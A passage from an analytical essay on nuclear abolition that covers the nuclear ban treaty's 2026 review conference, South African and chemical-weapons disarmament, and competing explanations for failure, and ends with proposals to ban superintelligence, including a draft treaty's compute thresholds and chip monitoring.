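Australia, by contrast, has moved somewhat closer to the treaty. In 2018 Anthony Albanese, then in opposition, persuaded the Labor Party to promise that it would sign and ratify the treaty in government. He became prime minister in 2022, but Australia has done neither. It has, however, stopped voting against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and now abstains, and it has observed every meeting. Kawasaki notes in a November 2026 newsletter on Australia that the country named Sharon Claydon, the deputy speaker of its lower house, to represent it at the review conference, and that she is its most senior representative so far. Campaigners have clearly influenced Australia's diplomacy, but its defence policy still depends on American nuclear protection.

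Japan has never observed a meeting of the treaty's parties. On 29 October 2026 a foreign ministry official told Japanese campaigners that the treaty could be an important "exit" on the way to a world without nuclear weapons. According to another 2026 newsletter by Kawasaki, on the case for Japan to attend, the official was cautious because Japan faces a severe security environment and because the government doubts that the treaty will produce much disarmament without any nuclear-armed states in it. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki appealed to the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, the next day and got a similarly cautious response.

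In 2018, both houses of parliament in neutral Switzerland told the government to sign the treaty. The government decided against joining that year and again in 2024, partly because it thought membership could complicate cooperation with NATO countries.

### What voters think

Public opinion is more favourable to the treaty than government policy is. Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog used two survey experiments to test how firm that support is. In such experiments, one randomly assigned group answers a question about joining the treaty straight away, while others first read an argument against it or learn who opposes it. Because the groups are otherwise alike on average, differences in their answers measure the effect of what they read.

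*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020) surveyed about 1,300 people and found that roughly 75 percent of the Japanese public supported joining the treaty. Just under 18 percent were opposed and about 7 percent were undecided. More than half of every demographic group supported joining. Some respondents read policy arguments of the kind the Japanese government uses, and others faced social pressure to oppose the treaty, but neither approach turned the public against it.

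In their American study, *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), the public also initially favored a ban. The study examined which messages would most weaken that support, and found that hostile messages could lower it. This matters because few Americans have heard of the treaty. If Congress ever seriously debated it, opponents would repeat those messages far more often than an experiment can.

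Both results show that voters would allow a government to join the treaty, but the theory of stigma depends on voters insisting that it join. Approving of the treaty in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, whereas a Japanese government that joined would have to renegotiate its defence arrangements with Washington. Japanese voters who favour the treaty have kept electing governments that reject it, presumably because they care more about prices, pensions and China. A party losing an election over the TPNW would be much stronger evidence of stigma than another poll.

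### The first review conference

The treaty's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Forty-six countries attended as observers. Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presided. South Africa's foreign minister argued from the country's experience that disarmament is a matter of political will. Melissa Parke, the head of ICAN, told delegates that there was "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability."

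The prohibition treaty's parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Six months earlier, the NPT's parties had failed to reach agreement for the third time in a row. Consensus was easier under the newer treaty because its parties had already settled the question that divides the NPT's members. They include no nuclear-armed state and no country that plans its defence around an ally's nuclear weapons the way Germany or Japan does.

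In their joint declaration, the treaty's states parties criticised "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called nuclear weapons a threat to every state's security (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also expressed alarm at the growing reliance on deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals. Kawasaki (2026) adds that they objected to arguments that make the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal. They asked nuclear-armed states, as they bring artificial intelligence into command and early-warning systems, to keep humans in control of any decision to use the weapons.

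The campaign first emphasised the burns, radiation and famine that nuclear weapons can cause. Governments such as Japan's accept the evidence of these harms and still want American protection, so the treaty's supporters now also have to argue that deterrence makes people less safe. The declaration asserts this, but the claim is unlikely to persuade a government that believes only nuclear weapons deter a stronger neighbour.

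Verification is the most practical part of the parties' work, because they would need a system ready if a nuclear-armed state ever joined. At their first meeting in 2022, they set the ten-year limit for destroying weapons, with a possible five-year extension, and gave countries hosting another's weapons 90 days to have them removed. They also set up a Scientific Advisory Group and a working group on how to verify disarmament. In September 2026 they were still discussing which techniques and what kind of international body inspectors would need. Verification was one of several subjects on the review conference's agenda, and Kawasaki (2026), writing from New York on the third day, reports that each got a little over an hour.

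The treaty's members have no warheads on which to practise verification, and the countries that do have them do not take part. The members could still do useful work on accounting for nuclear material, which many of them know from civilian inspections.

The parties will next meet in New York from 27 November to 1 December 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

### Help for people harmed by nuclear tests

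The treaty has come closest to changing something directly by helping victims, which its parties can do without cooperation from the nuclear-armed states. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 tests, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested in the 1950s and 1960s, have led the work. In 2023 they took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where only Britain, France, Russia and North Korea opposed their resolution on helping victims and cleaning up test sites. ICAN's *At the UN* (2026) describes them pressing the case again in September 2026, together with the Marshall Islands.

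Money has been harder to find. The parties have discussed an international trust fund since 2022. Campaigners hoped that the review conference would create one, but the parties instead set up a special committee to work out how to run and finance it. They also agreed on a scheme to match affected countries with donors, as Horaguchi (2026) reports in *Akahata*, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party.

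The delay reflects a flaw in the treaty's design. Because the treaty binds only its parties, Kazakhstan and Kiribati took on a legal duty to their own victims when they joined, while the countries that tested weapons there owe nothing under it. Any fund would therefore depend on parties such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand paying for damage done by richer and more powerful countries. No fund exists yet, and the treaty has so far brought survivors more recognition than medical care.

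During the week of the conference, the French National Assembly voted to expand support for people harmed by French nuclear tests in Algeria and French Polynesia, according to ICAN. France rejects the treaty but has had a compensation law since 2010, and Polynesian survivors had campaigned long before that. The treaty may have given them a larger audience, but they could well have won the vote without it.

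The treaty has more clearly benefited research. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (2026), a federation of doctors' groups, told the conference about two new international studies. The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel to carry out its first comprehensive study of the effects of nuclear war in nearly four decades, and the World Health Organization is updating an assessment more than thirty years old. Ireland and New Zealand, both parties to the treaty, proposed the UN panel, and Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

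### A slow norm or the wrong targets?

Supporters say it is far too early to judge the treaty. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 but did not agree to ban their possession until 1993. Supporters also think the nuclear-armed states' hostility shows that the treaty matters, since those states would not lobby against a treaty they thought harmless. They cite the G20 summit in Bali in November 2022 as an early success. Leaders of the largest economies, along with Russia's delegation, agreed there that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Five months earlier in Vienna, the treaty's parties had condemned all nuclear threats.

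The Bali statement is weaker evidence of the treaty's influence than it appears. China and India had their own reasons for not wanting Russia to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and both had said so. Russia also kept making threats after agreeing to the text. The American lobbying shows that Washington feared the treaty would affect its allies, but since 2022 those allies have moved towards nuclear weapons.

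Critics make two main complaints. One is that the treaty binds only countries with nothing to give up. This is broadly true of the current members, although Kazakhstan is a partial exception and joining closed off options such as hosting an ally's weapons. The other is that the treaty puts pressure mainly on democracies, where campaigners have the most influence. In Vienna in 2022, the parties condemned nuclear threats without naming Russia, which had made such threats when it invaded Ukraine four months earlier.

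So far this pressure has not weakened NATO's nuclear arrangements. No host country has sent back American bombs because of the treaty, and Britain is joining nuclear sharing. Critics cannot easily argue both that the treaty is useless and that it has damaged Western security.

Even groups that share the goal of abolition are now frustrated. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association's statement to the conference, Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with reinforcing norms against nuclear threats, use, sharing and testing. But she said it "has not put adequate pressure" on the nuclear-weapon states and was not, by itself, an adequate response to the danger. She wanted the treaty's parties to press Washington, Moscow and Beijing to freeze their forces and negotiate seriously.

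The two sides agree about much of what has happened so far but expect different things later. People who think norms need fifty years to take hold and people who think this one will fail would both have predicted few results by 2026, so the past nine years provide little evidence about which view is right.

| | Would favour the supporters | Would favour the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A country that relies on American nuclear protection joins | New parties come only from regions already free of nuclear weapons |
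| Hosting | A host has the weapons removed and cites the treaty | More countries ask to host them |
| Politics | A government loses votes or office over its nuclear policy | Polls stay favourable and policy does not move |
| Investment | A producer struggles to finance nuclear work | Funds drop their exclusions when security worsens |
| Russia and China | Either makes a concession after pressure from the treaty's parties | Only Western governments face pressure |
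| Nuclear-armed states | One gives up weapons that it still considers useful | They retire only weapons they no longer want |

Most of the evidence falls in the right-hand column, which should lower confidence in the theory of stigma somewhat, though not by much, because the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection would have made any new norm against nuclear weapons hard to establish. Supporters could make their case easier to test by setting a deadline. If no country under American protection has joined by 2037, twenty years after the vote, it will be hard to keep arguing that the treaty is too new to judge.

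The treaty's parties could test the complaint about democracies much sooner. Many parties have closer relations with Russia and China than any NATO member does. South Africa, for example, is in the BRICS group of large developing economies with both countries, and Kazakhstan borders both. If the parties raised nuclear weapons directly with Moscow and Beijing, as Flatoff recommended, the treaty would no longer have to depend on public protest to reach those governments.

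## Why these efforts stopped short when other weapons were eliminated

South Africa, a party to the prohibition treaty, is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Governments have also destroyed every stockpile declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Comparing these two cases with the four failed attempts at nuclear abolition suggests which obstacles mattered most.

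### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's white minority government built its bombs while its army was fighting in Angola and Namibia. In July 1979 a government committee recommended making seven bombs, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Ten years later the country had six and part of a seventh. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each contained 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have exploded with the force of 10,000 to 18,000 tonnes of TNT, about as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* notes that the bombs did not fit any missile South Africa had, so aircraft would have had to drop them.

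South Africa's government wanted nuclear bombs mainly to put pressure on Washington. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it would tell Western governments privately that it had nuclear weapons. If they still did not help, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one. By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, this plan had lost most of its purpose. Cuba had agreed the previous December to withdraw its troops from Angola, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) give equal weight to events inside South Africa, where decades of resistance had brought apartheid close to its end. De Klerk wanted the country to be accepted abroad again, and joining the NPT would help.

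Some observers suspect that de Klerk also wanted to keep the bomb from a future government led by the African National Congress, the main anti-apartheid movement, though he denied it. The timing is suggestive, since he ordered the weapons destroyed on 26 February 1990, fifteen days after releasing Nelson Mandela from prison. But the military threat had been fading for more than a year, which would have been enough reason to destroy them.

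South African technicians took the bombs apart and destroyed the drawings and computer software. Waldo Stumpf of the Atomic Energy Corporation writes that they had finished before South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. De Klerk did not tell outsiders that the bombs had existed. When IAEA inspectors arrived that November to check the country's nuclear material, they found about 400 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Seven bombs would have needed 350 to 420 kilograms, and the inspectors soon suspected that the uranium had come from bombs. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993.

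Before South Africa, the IAEA had never had to verify that a country had dismantled nuclear explosives, according to NonProArchive's *South Africa* (2023). Its teams worked there from April to August 1993. Because officials had destroyed many records, the inspectors used thousands of pages of other documents to reconstruct how much uranium the country had made. In *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos describe checking the inventory as complex, even with South Africa's cooperation. On 19 August 1994 the agency confirmed that the six bombs and the unfinished seventh were gone, according to South African History Online.

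South Africa could disarm in secret and prove it later because no rival was waiting for proof. India would be very unlikely to accept the same procedure from Pakistan. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* reports that South Africa also ended its chemical and biological weapons programmes in these years, both without outside verification.

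### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons let governments keep them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. This compromise lasted nearly seventy years, though Iraq violated the ban in the 1980s by using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stockpiles, agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of those they had. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession, opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997.

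The American armed forces no longer much wanted their chemical weapons. In 1985 Congress had ordered the Army to destroy its old chemical munitions, partly to make way for a newer type that the United States later stopped producing. The government still proposed keeping 2 percent of the stockpile as insurance until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. President George H. W. Bush dropped this condition in May 1991, soon after American forces had defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using their own.

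The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection anywhere in its territory at short notice, although no party has ever done so. Countries outside the convention cannot buy certain chemicals from members, so their industries have a reason to want to join.

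Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its share in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed the same day that no declared stockpile remained. The American effort took more than thirty years, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. Both countries missed even the extended deadline of 2012, but inspectors could see the work continuing, and the other parties mostly tolerated the delay.

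Some states probably kept chemical weapons they had not declared, as an AFP report carried by SpaceWar mentioned at the time. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but international investigators later found that its air force had carried out further attacks with sarin and chlorine. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia had supposedly destroyed its entire stockpile, a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, England. Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies both charges.

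These are serious violations, and inspectors neither prevented them nor found all of Syria's weapons. Yet no party has left the convention over them or openly started to rebuild a chemical arsenal.

### Five explanations

Common explanations for the failure of nuclear abolition cite five obstacles. If an obstacle does explain the failure, it should be present in the four nuclear attempts and absent, or much weaker, in South Africa's disarmament and the chemical weapons ban.

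| Case | Owners valued the weapon for security | Allies or domestic institutions could block | Each side wanted a hedge against cheating | Supporters had no leverage over owners | Management made it easier to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the leaders themselves proposed it | Yes |
| NPT promise | Yes | Yes | Hardly tested | Yes, after 1995 | Yes |
| Global Zero and Prague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
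| Prohibition treaty | Yes | Yes | Hardly tested | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No longer | No | No | Partly | No |
| Chemical weapons | Very little | Yes, but they agreed | Yes, until 1991 | No, the main owners led | Yes, from 1925 |

How much the owners valued the weapon is the explanation that best fits all six cases. It risks being circular, because the easiest evidence that a government no longer values a weapon is that it gave the weapon up. But both successful cases have earlier evidence. Cuba agreed to leave Angola fourteen months before de Klerk gave his order, and Congress voted to destroy the old chemical munitions more than seven years before the convention existed. By contrast, none of the five nuclear-weapon states planned to do without nuclear weapons, even in the 1990s, when relations were at their friendliest.

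Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation. Members of the chemical convention have tolerated cheating because a hidden stock of nerve agent would not let Syria or Russia defeat a major power, and a country attacked with it could respond with stronger weapons. A government that gave up nuclear weapons would have nothing stronger to fall back on, so hidden bombs would worry it far more. South Africa had less reason to worry when it gave up its bombs, because it had the strongest army in its region and no nuclear-armed neighbour. The desire to keep a weapon as a hedge therefore depends largely on how much damage it can do and what else could deter its use.

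Vetoes mattered most at Reykjavik, where Reagan wanted abolition but gave it up within four days because almost nobody around him agreed. In South Africa, de Klerk needed only a small circle of officials, and no ally relied on his bombs. The US Senate could have blocked the Chemical Weapons Convention but approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than necessary, with the American chemical industry in favour. This suggests that opponents with a veto use it mainly when they think the weapon is worth keeping.

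A lack of leverage over the nuclear-weapon states does not explain the failure at Reykjavik, where the leaders with the two largest arsenals made the proposal themselves. It better explains the NPT's record. The nuclear-weapon states made concessions the one time the other parties could threaten to let the treaty lapse. In *On Theories of Change*, the American analyst Heather Williams (2026), who defends the managed regime, agrees that making the treaty permanent reduced that leverage. Parties could still threaten to leave together, but Pretorius and Sauer, who ask when that would be legitimate, note that arms control experts treat the subject as taboo.

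Outside pressure can make a weak state give up its weapons, as the threat of air strikes did with Syria. The evidence from South Africa is less clear. The United States pressed it to accept non-proliferation rules throughout the 1980s, but *Sunset over atomic apartheid* says the Reagan administration also wanted closer nuclear relations with Pretoria because of the Cold War. The pressure succeeded only once South Africa had less use for its bombs.

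### How management could displace abolition

The remaining explanation is that arms control and non-proliferation have made nuclear weapons seem safe enough to keep. Each treaty or inspection reduces the danger a little, so governments can keep taking small steps and postpone abolition. People who want abolition may spend their careers on those small steps.

Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka developed this argument in *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), their term for the government agencies, think tanks, university programmes and campaign groups that work on nuclear danger. They argue that during the Cold War these organisations could either insist on disarmament and achieve nothing, or concentrate on what the superpowers would accept. Most chose the second course. Some worked on modest arms control and on stopping new countries from getting the bomb, while others defended the unequal system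 as a source of order.

Craig and Ruzicka think this was sensible until the Cold War ended. They blame the complex for its actions in 1995, when leading experts campaigned to extend the NPT permanently and warned of chaos if it wasn't. They attribute the campaign partly to money, since these organisations would have lost their purpose, and probably their funding from Western governments and foundations, if the treaty had lapsed.

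Grants may explain why a think tank supported the extension, but not why governments did. Thabo Mbeki did not depend on a grant when he overruled officials who wanted renewable periods. Canada, which led the public campaign for permanence, presumably felt safer with the treaty than without it. Craig and Ruzicka themselves say that industrial countries accept the arrangement as long as they feel secure.

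They also describe three harms of the arrangement. By treating the spread of nuclear weapons as intolerable while accepting existing arsenals, the complex gives powerful countries a permanent justification for war, as in Iraq in 2003. It makes governments cynical about the disarmament promise, so that in a more dangerous world they may build bombs of their own. It also pushes aside more radical ideas. They predicted that another war like Iraq was "bound to occur", and the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Their warning about the spread of weapons has less support so far, since no new country has acquired the bomb since they wrote.

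In *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, the Norwegian political scientist Kjølv Egeland (2021) argues that the distant goal of a world without nuclear weapons helps to justify the current nuclear order. The United States and the Soviet Union were at first reluctant to put disarmament in the NPT. They accepted Article VI after several countries made clear that they would not join a treaty that gave them permanent second-class status. The article let governments describe the inequality as temporary and treat nuclear weapons as legitimate for the time being, without having to say how long that would be.

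On this reading, the 2007 article by Shultz and the other former officials did less for abolition than most people thought. They called for a vision of a world without nuclear weapons, but also for stable deterrence and, later, a modernised weapons complex. Egeland finds the same combination in many official statements and expert reports. These describe the present as unusually dangerous and propose a list of practical steps, most of which governments have failed to complete since the 1960s.

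Egeland argues that a promise few people believe can keep such a system going because officials who don't believe it often go along with it anyway, expecting someone more powerful to block any real change. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, asked Congress for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he believed a smaller request would not be credible. Others maintain the promise because they fear what would happen without it. Richard Butler, a former Australian disarmament ambassador, wrote that if the nuclear-weapon states admitted they had no intention of disarming, some countries would start weapons programmes.

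Egeland also shows how experts discourage change. In 2009 Germany's new coalition government promised to work to remove American nuclear bombs from its territory. Former British and American officials accused it of wanting others to run nuclear risks on its behalf, and a French research institute published a warning that Moscow would be delighted. The bombs stayed in Germany. Press coverage can have a similar effect by directing attention away from the established nuclear powers and towards other countries. Egeland counted 728 New York Times articles from 2017 to 2019 that mentioned nuclear weapons. Just over two-thirds were about Iran or North Korea, and only 30 discussed modernisation or arms racing by the established powers.

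Part of Egeland's argument is hard to test. If a government carries out a disarmament step, he can say that the step makes the remaining weapons look respectable, and if it does not, that the promise was empty. His claims are also in some tension, because he thinks the disarmament promise holds the system together but rejects the common fear that the NPT would collapse if the promise failed, on the grounds that support for the treaty has never been higher. If the treaty can survive without the promise, the promise may do little to hold the system together. The German case is better evidence, because a government proposed a definite change and then abandoned it. But the critics' main worry was the security of the alliance, so the case supports the argument about allies' vetoes at least as well.

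### Luck

Managing nuclear weapons can make them seem tolerable only if people believe that management has worked. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist whose research Egeland relies on, argues that officials and scholars give management too much credit, because some crises ended well through luck. By luck he means, roughly, that nobody's planning or control explains the outcome.

The best-known example comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the captain wanted to arm the torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing, but no American plan had allowed for the torpedo or for Arkhipov. McNamara later said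 that both sides had "lucked out, absolutely lucked out". Hatfield's *Luck in War* contrasts this remark with Donald Rumsfeld's view that the West won the Cold War through courage and resolve.

People would tend to feel safer with each quiet decade even if luck had prevented some wars and the danger had stayed the same. The Carnegie Council and Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Nuclear Complacency* (2025), which drew on a meeting of experts, calls complacency an "unexpected and difficult challenge".

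Pelopidas's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the world's survival as proof that managing nuclear weapons works, but it does not show how much of the safety was luck. Arkhipov's judgment was lucky for Washington, but navies choose and train officers partly for their judgment. The argument also does not favour abolition in particular, since governments would need some luck in the transition to a disarmed world too.

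### The case that management was the achievement

Defenders of the managed regime think its critics compare it with abolition, which was never a realistic option. William Walker, the scholar who did most to develop the idea of a nuclear order, wrote that the only alternative was "a highly conflictual and destructive disorder". In the defenders' view, arms control was what governments could agree on when abolition was out of reach, and it made the world safer without taking abolition's place.

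The political scientist Joseph Nye defended this position on moral grounds in the 1980s, in an argument that Craig and Ruzicka summarise. He thought it could be acceptable for only some countries to have nuclear weapons if they kept them for self-defence, took special care to avoid using them, respected other countries' independence and worked to rely on them less. He judged that spreading the weapons more evenly, or trying to abolish them, would make nuclear war more likely. Critics can hold the nuclear-armed states to these conditions, and Russia's threats over Ukraine are hard to reconcile with the first three.

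The slow spread of the bomb is the strongest evidence for management. Scheinman (2021), a former American diplomat, recalls predictions in the 1960s that 20 to 25 countries might soon have nuclear weapons, whereas only nine have them now. He credits the NPT's rules, cooperation between the major powers, American promises to protect allies, and direct pressure that stopped secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Pelopidas argues that the forecasts were poor because they assumed that most countries able to build a bomb would want one. Egeland adds that eight of the ten countries that have made nuclear explosives had done so by the end of the 1970s. Both sides are probably right about different countries. Most countries never tried to build a bomb, so the NPT cannot be credited with stopping them, but South Korea and Taiwan did try.

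Williams similarly finds that reductions happened when nuclear-armed states saw a shared interest in having fewer weapons, usually because relations had improved, and mostly through treaties with inspections. The United States dismantled 11,683 warheads between 1994 and 2020. Egeland partly agrees, concluding in his 2017 doctoral thesis that no warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. Williams infers that governments should work on reducing risks and improving relations, and that the treaty's supporters should do more to hold states to their existing obligations, while Egeland infers that UN and NPT meetings have mainly helped the system keep its legitimacy. He finds that governments set up new disarmament forums in the late 1970s, the 1990s and the 2010s, each time after countries without nuclear weapons had lost faith in the old ones.

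Defenders also argue that pushing for abolition can backfire. Brookings' *A Skeptic's Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (2010) warns that countries such as Japan, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Taiwan might seek their own bombs if serious American talk of disarmament convinced them that they could no longer rely on the United States. Since then, doubts about American commitment have given allies more to fear than American plans to disarm. But those doubts have made several European governments want more nuclear protection, as its argument would suggest.

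In *Who stole disarmament?*, Egeland (2020) argues that people exaggerate past progress towards abolition to defend the existing system against new approaches, such as the prohibition treaty. A country that cuts its arsenal from 20,000 warheads to 4,000 can still destroy any enemy, so the cut may bring elimination no nearer. This is a fair point about abolition, but it undervalues the other benefits of the cuts, which limit the damage in a war and leave fewer weapons that someone could steal or set off by accident.

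Craig and Ruzicka, surprisingly, give the defenders some of their best support. Like Glaser, they expect the fear of hidden warheads to stop sovereign states from giving up their last nuclear weapons. Their solution is a world government that controls all nuclear technology. If they are right, the think tanks displaced a debate about world government in 1995, rather than an achievable disarmament treaty. That debate would have been worth having, but it was unlikely to lead to a world government.

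### Which explanations hold up

Managing nuclear weapons through arms control made Reagan's retreat from abolition easier but did not cause it. Reykjavik is the best place to look for arms control displacing abolition, because the documents show the Joint Chiefs steering Reagan back to the 50 percent cut, a respectable goal that was already half negotiated. But the Chiefs' reasons were about Soviet armies and the defence of Europe, and they would have opposed giving up the missiles even if there had been no smaller goal to return to.

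Chemical weapons raise another difficulty for the theory. Governments managed them under a ban on use for nearly seventy years before abolishing them. The long delay supports the view that management postpones abolition, but the eventual abolition could also mean that management prepared the way. South Africa also used the managed regime when it gave up its nuclear weapons. De Klerk could join the NPT in return for disarming, and the IAEA could verify that the weapons were gone.

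If the theory is right that managing nuclear weapons keeps people from demanding abolition, demand should rise when management visibly fails. It did rise among countries without nuclear weapons, whose frustration with the NPT led to the prohibition treaty. But nuclear-armed states and their allies have responded to the expiry of New START and the failure of the last three NPT review conferences by building or requesting more nuclear weapons. Management therefore seems to have weakened outside pressure for abolition, while the nuclear-armed states had other reasons for keeping their weapons.

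The cases best support the simplest explanation, that governments kept nuclear weapons because they still thought they needed them. Fear of cheating is the next strongest, because it would remain a problem even among governments that wanted to disarm. Vetoes and lack of leverage made disarmament harder in particular cases. The argument about management is most convincing for the 1990s, when the threat had receded, countries without nuclear weapons briefly had leverage, and governments settled for principles and a review process. A harder bargain in 1995 might at least have produced a plan for elimination, though nobody can show that it would have produced elimination itself.

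Six cases cannot prove much of this. A factor unrelated to the outcome but present in exactly four of the six cases would match the four failures by chance one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to choose four cases from six. With five such factors, the chance that at least one would match is 1 − (14/15)^5, or about 29 percent. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because the four nuclear attempts are not really separate cases. They involved many of the same governments, the same Senate and even some of the same people. Anyone who fills in a table like the one above also judges the factors already knowing the outcomes.

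President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them. This partly supports the view that governments give up weapons they do not need. Most governments accepted a ban in 1972, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, which shows that a signature guarantees little without verification.

Ukraine and Libya suggest that governments can also come to value nuclear weapons more after another country disarms. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s, in return for assurances that Russia later broke, though retellings often omit that Ukraine never had full control of the warheads. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, before it had built a bomb, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. Peace Magazine's *Disarming Weapons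 of Mass Destruction* describes a country that disarms as facing a choice between becoming a South Africa or a Libya. Högklint, in *The Four Not So Noble Truths About Nuclear Governance*, puts the lack of credible security guarantees first among the failures he finds in Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran. South Africa needed no such guarantee, because the threat that had led it to build the bomb had already gone.

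## Proposals to ban superintelligence or pause frontier AI

Every attempt at nuclear abolition began after a country had the bomb. Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, does not exist yet, so campaigners want governments to stop anyone from building it. Since 2025 they have produced a public statement, a draft treaty and bills in the US Congress and the British Parliament.

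People tend to call all of these proposals "bans", though they differ. A permanent ban would outlaw superintelligence whatever researchers later learned about controlling it. A conditional ban would last until there was good reason to think superintelligence safe. A pause would temporarily stop companies from training the most powerful models, including models well short of superintelligence. Mandatory testing would let companies keep building as long as their models passed. Testing resembles arms control, because both are meant to make a dangerous technology safer while its owners keep it.

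The best-known call for a pause came in 2023, when more than 1,000 technologists and scientists asked AI companies to stop for at least six months, but the companies carried on. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. It quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying much the same about slowing down. Such offers commit the companies to little until someone can show each of them what its rivals are doing.

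### The October 2025 statement

The most widely signed proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers would do so "safely and controllably".

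The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the signatories the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. As with Global Zero's declaration, few of the famous signatories hold an office that would let them carry out what they signed.

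Both conditions would have to be met, so even if scientists agreed that they could build superintelligence safely, it would still be banned until the public wanted it. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, and it sets no limits on research that might lead to superintelligence. Conditions have mostly hindered nuclear disarmament, because the nuclear-weapon states could keep their weapons by arguing that the time was not right. Once a ban on superintelligence existed, an unmet condition would keep it in place, so any doubt would favour the ban's supporters.

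### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, has drafted a treaty that fills in many of the missing details. MIRI published the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters say that they are not policymakers or experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

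The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the working rules apply to things inspectors can count, mainly the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The country reports it beforehand and submits the code. The treaty's agency can refuse or monitor it, and 30 days without a reply counts as approval |
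| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The last rule would also cover every model built before the treaty took effect. Companies could keep running those models but could not improve them much. A new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, could change the limits, for instance if better training methods made smaller runs dangerous. Its executive council could also allow exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

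To enforce the limits, the agency would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every large group of AI chips into declared sites. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would monitor the sites with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether the results matched. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The agency would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and would count broken chips as working until it had certified that they were destroyed.

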